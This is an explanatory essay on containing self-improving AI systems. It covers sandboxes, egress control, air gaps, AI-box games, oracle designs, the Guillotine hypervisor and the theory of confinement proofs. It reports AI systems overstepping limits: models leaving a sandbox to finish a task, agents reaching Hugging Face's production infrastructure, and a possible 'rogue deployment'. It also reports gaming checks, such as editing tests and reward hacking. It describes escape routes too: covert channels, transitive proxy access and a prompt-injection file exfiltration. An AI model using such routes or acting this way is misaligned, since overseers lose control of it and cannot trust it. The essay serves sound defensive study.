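# Containing self-improving AI systems: network hardening, air gaps and the limits of isolation standards

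## What does it mean to contain a self-improving AI system?

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can read, change or reach only what its operators have chosen to expose. Hardware, software and procedures enforce these limits without depending on the system's cooperation. Older texts call this boxing or confinement. It became everyday engineering with the arrival of agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can run commands, edit files and open network connections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes containment as supervising what an agent is able to do, as opposed to watching what it does.

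A self-improving AI system is one whose output changes its own code, weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), tools or training, or those of its successor. Containing such a system is awkward because its operators run it in order to let out the code and data it produces, which go into the next model.

A claim that an AI system is contained is vague unless its operators state what is inside the boundary, what the system must not be able to reach, and which channels cross the boundary. Consider a coding agent whose task is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The commands it runs and its working copy of the program are inside the boundary. The agent should not be able to reach the company's passwords, its other machines or the open internet. From the start, one channel brings the task in and another sends the finished code out. Halfway through the task, the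 agent finds that it needs a software package, such as a numerical library, that isn't installed on its machine.

### Installing one package

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach. A common, lightweight kind is the container, a set of processes isolated from the others on the same machine but sharing its operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and devices. If the new package carries code that exploits a flaw in that kernel, it can escape the container. A virtual machine (VM) adds more barriers. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

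Fetching the library requires egress, network traffic that leaves the environment. With unrestricted egress, the agent could download from anywhere and send anything to anyone, so operators write an allowlist of the only destinations it may contact. Here the list might contain just a public package registry. A stricter design gives the agent no route to the internet and provides a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages on its behalf. But the proxy itself has internet access. If the agent can make the proxy do anything besides fetch packages, it has indirect access to the internet, called transitive access. It might do this by exploiting a careless setting or a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and has not fixed.

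An air-gapped system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so somebody must carry the library in by hand. If any traffic remains, a covert channel is possible, which is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, the names and timing of package requests could spell out a message even if every request were legitimate.

AI systems differ in which parts they keep inside a sandbox. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes a toolkit that runs model-written code in a sandbox but keeps the model, the control loop that drives the agent, and credentials outside it. Anthropic first ran the whole agent loop of Cowork, its desktop agent, inside a virtual machine, and no outside process had the authority to grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual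 machine failed to start, so the engineers moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. They judge the loss of security minimal. OpenAI's August 2026 requirements for its own research systems call for stronger sandboxes both for model-generated code and for any software that a model's output could compromise while processing it, which could include a log viewer or a grading script.

### Four different failures

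"The AI got out" can describe four quite different events, and a barrier against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The system may change itself. The coding agent could, for example, edit the test that checks its work, or rewrite an instructions file that it will load next time. Network controls don't prevent this, because nothing leaves the machine. Operators need to deny the system write access to whatever defines, scores or supervises it, and to review its proposed changes before they reach the live code. That review is becoming partly automated. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge, and the company estimates in *When AI builds itself* that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but roughly two thirds of the bugs would have passed, even though they were accidents that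 nobody had tried to hide.

A self-improving AI system may act on outside systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Egress control is the natural barrier to this, along with a small attack surface. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that something inside the boundary can interact with.

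The system may send out information, including its own weights. A large model's weights fill an enormous file, so a cap on outgoing data gives them real protection, but a password fits into one short request that no practical cap would block. Keeping small secrets out of the sandbox protects them better. Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds a workaround.

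The system may also pass messages to other runs. A note in a shared folder, a cached file or a stored memory can carry what one run learned into another without any traffic crossing the outer boundary. Wiping the workspace after each session and giving each run separate storage both help. Anthropic's claude.ai deletes its file system when the session ends, but the company warns that more and more of an agent's context now survives between sessions. The agent reloads any malicious instruction in that context each time it starts. This is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook in a self-improving system, because such a system improves by passing lessons from one run to the next.

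### How AI systems improve AI systems today

In current practice, AI self-improvement mostly happens through a development process that includes people. Models write code that engineers merge, propose and run experiments, and train on their own attempts. This differs from what the term "self-improving" tends to suggest, which is a program that rewrites its own weights while it runs.

Most of the figures for code come from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, according to the stock-market filing summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the share of contributions was above 90% and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That multiple is a poor measure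 of productivity. When Anthropic published an earlier multiple of eight, it cautioned that lines of code measure quantity and that the number almost certainly overstated the true gain.

The evidence on experiments comes with more caveats. Anthropic gives each new model the task in the running example, making a small training program run faster while it still passes fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading these results as speedups of real training. In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained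 on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Models still lag in research judgment. Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong track. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

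Training on attempts uses reinforcement. The model tries a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. If an attempt succeeded by reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, training makes the model more likely to do it again. What the model discovers in one run carries over to the next model by design. The model is also least finished at this stage. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it treats research environments differently from products because internal models may still be partway through alignment and researchers deliberately put them under adverse conditions.

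Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index is based on internal work records such as Slack messages and uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used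 internal platform.

These are a company's measurements of itself, shortly before a stock-market listing. An outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes its finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also gave many warnings, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists: the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the staff polls claiming twelvefold productivity are very weak evidence. Readers cannot verify much of the assessment because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)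 discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), endorsed many of METR's conclusions and relayed its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The exact multiple is uncertain, but this hardly matters for containment. If models write most of a laboratory's code, most of what they write leaves the sandbox by an authorised route and later runs elsewhere with different permissions. The coding agent's patch may add the new library to the training program itself. A boundary around the agent's machine does not cover that, so the operators have to extend it to include the pipeline.

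### Why useful systems leak

Every file, package or answer that crosses the boundary is useful to the user, but it could also carry something harmful across. The library that the agent installs is code written by someone else. The agent will also read the library's documentation, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). The finished program goes to people who trust it and machines configured to accept it.

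An outside researcher's report on Cowork showed Anthropic how much a single allowlist entry can permit. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service because the product cannot function without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions for the agent to upload other files there, to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the traffic because the destination was approved. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it permits every function available at the destination.

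Closing channels can make an AI system less useful. Code execution on claude.ai takes place in a throwaway container, where the agent can do little harm but has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on an "offline world" of stored web pages. This setup may have the same limitation as a similar feature in ChatGPT, for which OpenAI's help page warns that the model may be unable to retrieve pages missing from the store. The separation is also incomplete, since running and monitoring the experiments requires some outside connections. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres to cut those connections as well. Isolation can also hinder defenders, as it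 did when the barrier that confined the agent to Cowork's virtual machine kept corporate security software from monitoring what happened inside.

Isolation can sometimes make an AI system more useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user's permission before each risky step. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A sandbox with the network off by default cut the number of prompts by 84%, so the agent could work with fewer interruptions. Isolation and usefulness conflict when the task itself needs something from outside the sandbox, as installing a package does.

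### Containment and training

The other main approach is alignment, which means training a model to have the right goals, or at least to behave as if it did. Anthropic distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every new capability and permission, and containment limits how large it can get.

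Training alone does not remove all the risk. In a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate was around 5 to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. In some cases, a well-behaved model has no reason to object. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction for Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from the legitimate user, and a human contractor would probably have complied as well. Blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the transfer regardless of anyone's intent.

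There is also reason to doubt that training reliably stops AI systems from trying to evade control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents working inside those companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its own models have left a sandbox to finish a task.

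Containment without alignment fails when a system does harm through the access it needs for its work. An agent that may edit a folder can ruin the folder, and isolating the agent from everything else does not prevent that. With a self-improving system, the folder may contain the next model's training code. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors. The misalignment would spread through the work itself, which the operators cannot block without giving up the reason for running the system.

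## How have researchers proposed to box an advanced AI?

Early writers on boxing worried more about the people guarding the AI than about the box itself. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared a confined AI to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge thought the prisoner would, over what felt to him like years, come up with helpful advice that also happened to set him free.

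### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. Two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. One plays an AI far more intelligent than any human, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. He is known to have played three more games later, for much larger stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

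The rules, which he wrote down after the second game, limit the test to the claim that such an AI could use text alone to change the mind of a person who has firmly decided not to release it. The AI player may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and cannot consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on something the AI has made.

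Players in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment may reveal only the outcome. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and concluding that they would have held out. But the secrecy also means that nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in to something a real AI could say. Some readers suspected that Yudkowsky had won by arguing that a reported release would make people take AI risk more seriously. He denied using any such trick, but nobody can verify this without a transcript. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

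In games between other players, both sides have won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of giving in. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A reader commented there that he would ask a real AI for a night to think and then discuss its argument with other people, which the rules forbid. A laboratory can insist on both, so the games are weak evidence about how a well-run laboratory would fare. They also leave out easier escape routes, such as getting a careless employee to run a file, which would not require anyone's informed consent. At most, the games are a reason not to give one person sole power to release a system.

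### A box that lets nothing out

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether an AI was benign in a simulated world before giving it any access to the real one. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists his conditions. Developers would create the AI inside the simulation, give it no input from outside and go slowly. They would also allow no "red pills", a reference to *The Matrix*, meaning anything that would reveal to the AI that its world was simulated. The developers could watch the AI, but it must not be able to perceive their reactions, since it could learn from those reactions how to manipulate them.

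Chalmers also pointed out that a perfectly leakproof box would be useless to its owners, because if nothing inside could affect them, they could neither learn from the AI nor use anything it made. Even watching the AI creates a leak, because what the watchers see may change what they do. He came to think that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

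### Narrow outputs

One reply to Chalmers is that a small leak may be good enough. If the output is too narrow to carry a persuasive argument or a working program, but wide enough to answer a question, the owners can still use the system. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for it. He ranked set-ups by how much information the AI can receive and send, from unrestricted input and output to none of either. Between these extremes, operators can restrict the input, the output or both in steps.

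*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes one of the strictest usable settings. The AI answers a small number of yes/no questions, and a secure mechanism shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Each answer carries one bit, so ten answers can form only 1,024 different messages, far too few to convey an argument. The shuffling prevents the AI from encoding a message in the order of its answers.

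Even a one-bit answer can do harm if someone acts on it. If an operator asks whether a newly trained successor is safe to release, a false "yes" would be as damaging as anything the AI could say to a gatekeeper. Narrow outputs are therefore most valuable where people can check the answer by other means. In his work on "safe questions", Yampolskiy tried to identify which questions an operator can risk asking. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes all such limits on capability as temporary measures at best.

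An oracle is a less strict version of the same idea. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They propose an architecture for it and discuss possible controls. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, these include physical security, limits on what people may ask, and utility indifference, which means giving the AI goals that leave it nothing to gain by influencing some event, such as its own shutdown.

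In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people can fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the answers. But he considers them strictly safer than general AIs, which can also answer questions but can do many other things besides. Operators can also add further precautions to an oracle. Bostrom later suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people only the answers on which all of them agreed. This would catch independent errors, but it would be less useful against shared errors, which might arise if developers trained the oracles on much the same data.

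A chatbot without tools is close to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The agents that now help build new models can also act through tools, so limiting their conversations leaves most of the containment problem unsolved.

### What a container has to do

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had already turned to computer security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Developers would want to test an AGI before using it, but the tests might be dangerous. An AGI would achieve many possible goals more easily by tampering with its test environment, copying itself onto the internet or manipulating its developers. The container is meant to make testing safe and the results believable. The 2017 guidelines state that containment is not a long-term solution. It should give developers time to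 build systems that learn human values and accept correction, after which they would no longer need the box.

A container for an advanced AI has to stop it from reaching other computers, falsifying test results, interfering with the monitoring, acquiring more computing power, or leaving a dormant copy of itself in a device's firmware, the built-in software that survives when the operators wipe the machine. It must also limit what the AI can say to people who don't understand the risks. And it must be convenient to use, because researchers may disable safeguards that get in their way.

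Babcock and colleagues sorted existing tools into five categories and found none that would do by itself.

| Tool | How it restricts a program | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Removes the connection to outside networks | Does not protect tests, monitoring or hardware from tampering |
| Language-based sandbox | Uses the rules of a programming language to keep new code from entering | Popular machine-learning libraries contain parts in C, a language without those protections |
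| Operating-system sandbox | Turns off most system functions before risky code starts | Researchers keep finding critical flaws in these products |
| Virtual machine | Uses processor features to separate one operating system from another | Has the same record of critical flaws |
| Instruction-level emulation | Imitates the processor in software, one instruction at a time | Slows computation heavily |

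The remark about flaws rests on a search of public vulnerability databases. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product the researchers examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and the steady rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. This history doesn't measure how often an AI could break out of the products. Experimenters have since studied that question with real models.

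Two features of AI work make isolation harder. Large models run on many linked machines, but the designers of isolation tools mostly had a single computer in mind. Models also need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of their arithmetic. The software that drives a GPU is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, so it has a large attack surface and mistakes in it can do serious damage. Babcock and colleagues suggested checking and limiting a program's requests to the GPU, but admitted that they did not yet know the best solution.

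Their main recommendation was to layer tools from different categories, because tools of the same type tend to share weaknesses. An AI would have to break the inner layer before it could probe the next. Between the layers, developers would put tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. A "technical" tripwire might detect that the AI had modified its own code. A "semantic" one would look for a plan to deceive the developers, which requires knowing how to read the AI's reasoning. An AI that set off a tripwire would lose whatever progress it had made. However, developers may switch a tripwire off if they think its alarm is false.

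How much of this a laboratory should use depends on the burden it imposes. The guidelines call virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes "light" containment, which is practical even for a team that doesn't believe its system is dangerous. "Medium" containment adds a modest burden, for example by keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, or by using specialised hardware. "Heavy" containment is meant for a superintelligence and includes the shuffled yes/no answers, a data centre in a very inaccessible place, and computation on encrypted data that the host cannot read. Babcock and colleagues doubted that anyone in a competitive race would accept these handicaps. The sandboxes and virtual machines that now hold coding agents count as light containment, which the guidelines describe as unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence.

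One assumption behind the guidelines was that hiding information from an AI would be easier than keeping secrets in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything it learns from. They would withhold books on psychology and negotiation, security manuals and details of the container. That assumption no longer holds for language models, which developers have trained on enormous collections of text from the web. A current model may well have been trained on the guidelines themselves. Operators can still hide the details of their own defences, but they can no longer withhold general knowledge of how sandboxes work.

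The guidelines specified a prototype and included no results from a finished container or escape test. Alexey Turchin (2021) later collected the field's ideas into what he called an idealised model of the best possible confinement, with successive levels of defence borrowed from nuclear power plant safety engineering. He too recommended it only as an additional measure that might stop some treacherous AIs.

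### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), the most detailed engineering proposal so far, describes a hypervisor for AI models that might try to break out. The design starts with the processor. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor run on the same cores and leave traces in the same caches, the small stores of recently used data. A guest can sometimes infer from these traces what the hypervisor has been doing, a leak known as a side channel. Mickens and colleagues consider side channels unacceptable because a model could use them to learn how its sandbox works.

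One proposal would separate the model's hardware from the hypervisor's. Some cores would run only the model's code and others only the hypervisor's, and each group would have its own memory and caches. No wiring would connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model would have no way to inspect the hypervisor. Private connections would let the hypervisor pause a model core, read all of its contents and change them, run it one instruction at a time, erase its caches or cut its power.

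Model cores also cannot directly operate a disk, network card or GPU. To use one, the model writes a request into a small area of memory shared with the hypervisor and signals a hypervisor core. If that core finds the request acceptable, the hypervisor operates the device, puts the result in the shared memory and signals back. The hypervisor grants each such channel, called a port, for one device and can log everything that passes through it. A filter limits the rate of signals so that a model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

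The hypervisor also fixes which regions of memory contain executable code, after which the model core cannot read those regions, overwrite them or create new ones. Mickens and colleagues intend this to prevent a model from improving itself by injecting new code while it runs, and they propose similar limits for the memory that holds its weights. The restriction does not necessarily stop a coding agent from running new scripts in languages such as Python, which use an interpreter, a program that reads a script and carries out its instructions. The processor treats the script as data, so running a new one need not create any new executable memory. Operators would have to exclude interpreters or inspect scripts before they ran.

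When a Guillotine machine connects to another computer, it presents a certificate indicating that the connection may involve a potentially dangerous AI, so that the other side can treat it with suspicion. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to keep models from working together to improve themselves. The certificate would help at a package proxy only if the proxy's operators had configured it to treat such connections differently.

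If the electronic barriers fail, the design relies on physical ones. It has six levels of isolation. At the "standard" level the model uses its ports under the normal restrictions, and "probation" adds limits or more logging. "Severed" closes every port but leaves the power on so that investigators can examine the model's memory. "Offline" cuts the power to all the cores and unplugs the network and power cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so someone has to replace them by hand before the system can run again. "Immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. The hypervisor and the control console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

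Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Relaxing the isolation takes five votes, and tightening it takes three. A manipulative model would therefore need to persuade five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need to persuade five to block a stricter level, since any three it failed to persuade could impose one. This is a considerable improvement on Yudkowsky's lone gatekeeper, at least if the administrators judge independently, though a single convincing but false report could mislead them all.

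*Guillotine* is a design paper from a 2025 workshop on operating systems, and it reports no chip, working prototype or attempted escape. Mickens and colleagues describe their discussion of AGI as necessarily speculative. Some of the parts have precedents. Apple's processors already lock down executable memory in a similar way, and other researchers have proved small hypervisors free of certain kinds of error, which Mickens and colleagues want done for theirs. Nobody has shown that the combination works or how much it would slow a large model. Speed could be a serious obstacle, because GPUs do most of a model's computing and every request to them would go through the hypervisor.

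The design also depends heavily on a "misbehaviour detector", which determines when the model has become dangerous. The rest of the system relies on its output. Mickens and colleagues list candidates, from filters on prompts and answers to methods that alter a model's internal activity as it computes, but treat the detector itself as a black box. The hardware can ensure that code leaves only through a monitored port, but a person or program still has to recognise that the code is harmful.

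The design also assumes that the attacker is a finished model, which receives inputs and produces outputs but is no longer being trained. Locking the weights makes sense for such a model. During training, however, the weights have to change at every step, so a laboratory that wanted the same protection for a self-improving system would have to decide which changes to allow.

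## Can containment be proved?

Testing a container shows only that the attempted attacks failed. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones that only a far more capable system would think of. Researchers have tried to prove that the program inside is harmless and, with much more success, that the barrier holds whatever the program does.

### Lampson's confinement problem

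The problem of proving that a barrier works is older than AI safety. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson concentrated on leaks because they are hard to notice and, unlike wrong answers, usually leave the customer with no evidence. He accepted that a confined program might stop working, but required that it be unable to leak data.

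He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious case, but a file lock also works. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, a service with read-only permission can still signal to its owner by opening and closing the file.

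Legitimate channels are ones the service has to use, such as the bill it sends to its owner. The amount on the bill can encode data. A fixed format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but cutting it to zero is much harder.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for a third kind of leak, such as the service's effect on the system's speed. The service can switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program can detect the difference. Later writers widened the term to include storage channels.

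The coding agent has all three kinds of channel. A package it leaves in the proxy's cache is a storage channel, the finished patch is a legitimate channel, and the timing of its package requests is a covert channel.

Under Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, a confined program can't call any other program or keep any data between runs. He thought this impractical, since even an innocent request to the operating system can leak information. A looser rule lets the confined program call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The operating system then has to block every channel. Lampson thought that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. Better debugging doesn't solve this, because *Architectural Implications of Covert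 Channels* points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines the channel's contents. The customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system can force the program to follow a fixed pattern of activity, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. If this uses too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that closing the storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, but closing the covert channel seems to cause an unreasonable loss of performance.

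Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it in advance. It does not suit an AI agent's main output, such as a patch, because an operator who could calculate the patch in advance would not need the agent.

### Noninterference

Lampson described leaks through examples, but proving that a system has none requires a definition. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provided one, called noninterference.

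They treat a computer as a machine that is always in some state. Its users, who can be people or programs, issue commands. One function gives the new state after each command, and another gives what each user sees in a given state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any of the users. Let view<sub>u</sub>(*w*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w* from its starting state, and let purge<sub>A</sub>(*w*) be the same sequence with all the commands of the confined program *A* deleted. Then *A* does not interfere with the outsiders if, for every sequence *w* and every outsider *u*,

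$$\mathrm{view}_u(w) = \mathrm{view}_u(\mathrm{purge}_A(w))$$

In words, outsiders see exactly what they would have seen if the confined program had done nothing.

Suppose the coding agent creates a file called F and an outsider then asks the system whether F exists. If the system answers "yes", it fails, because it would have answered "no" without the agent's command. To pass, it has to answer "no" whatever the agent has done. The condition covers every possible sequence of commands, so nobody has to predict which commands the agent will choose, or why.

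There are infinitely many sequences, but a proof does not have to go through them one at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the task to checks on single steps. The prover groups together the states that look the same to the outsider and then establishes three conditions:

- States in the same group give the outsider the same output.
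- If two states look the same to the outsider, they still look the same after the same command runs in both.
- A command from the confined program never changes how the state looks to the outsider.

If these hold for every single command, they hold for sequences of any length by induction, and noninterference follows.

Strict noninterference would make the coding agent useless, since its patch is supposed to change something outside. Rushby considers a similar case, a device that encrypts messages before they reach a network. Information may pass from the private side to the network only through the encryption unit, except for message headers, which must stay readable and have a second permitted route. The same kind of policy could require every patch to go through a reviewer. A proof would then establish that the agent cannot bypass the reviewer, but not that the reviewer is competent. Rushby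 treats what the intermediate components must do as a separate problem.

### The undecidability theorem

The alternative is to inspect programs first and run only the harmless ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can do this for every program. They call a superintelligent machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that stops everything, or that makes an occasional mistake, would not meet this definition.

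Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly in every case. Roughly, if one existed, somebody could write a program that consulted it about itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a procedure called Harm. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running them would harm people.
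2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T has stopped, runs a routine that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and has no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops on I, and "harmless" means that it never does.
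5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. It follows that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in all cases.

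The mathematics is sound and mostly not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to intelligence and conclude that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

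### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers usually want to know about a particular one. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code. Developers can also write programs that are easier to verify, or build larger systems only from verified parts, combined in ways that preserve the property they care about.

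This does not make verification easy. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver, which is the program that, among all programs of a given size on a very simple machine, writes the most symbols before stopping. For any fixed size, some procedure can identify it, but the procedures have to become more complex without limit as the size grows. The busy beaver with just five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. A large language model is far bigger and was not written to be easy to analyse.

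A cautious procedure can sort programs into "shown to be safe" and "not shown to be safe" rather than harmless and harmful, and the operators run only the first group. Such a checker could reject HaltHarm because it contains the harmful routine, without working out whether T ever stops. If T runs forever, the rejection is a mistake, but it only deprives the operators of a harmless program.

The 2021 paper says that approximate solutions are possible but leave an arbitrarily small yet positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is correct for exact classification, but the theorem doesn't imply that the checker must pass any harmful programs. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes the containment algorithm unusable. However, an operator can still use a checker that sometimes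 fails to finish, by giving it a deadline and refusing to run any program it hasn't approved by then. The drawback is that a cautious checker might reject nearly every program worth running.

Barriers don't require predicting what a program will do. A program on a machine with no network hardware cannot send an ordinary network message, whether or not it ever halts, and a timer can cut the machine's power after an hour even if nobody knows what the program was about to do. The theorem assumes that the machine has some operation that harms people, and a barrier is meant to remove that operation. This works well when the operation is network access but poorly when it is giving advice, as with oracles.

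Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about restricted programs. They say formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, but that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable for machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but that hardly makes people unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

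CSER's reply is weaker for a self-improving system than for AI in general. The coding agent writes and runs new programs, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. Without this ability, the agent would be useless. But the software underneath the agent changes rarely and can be small, and the operators can restrict it and try to prove that it confines any possible program.

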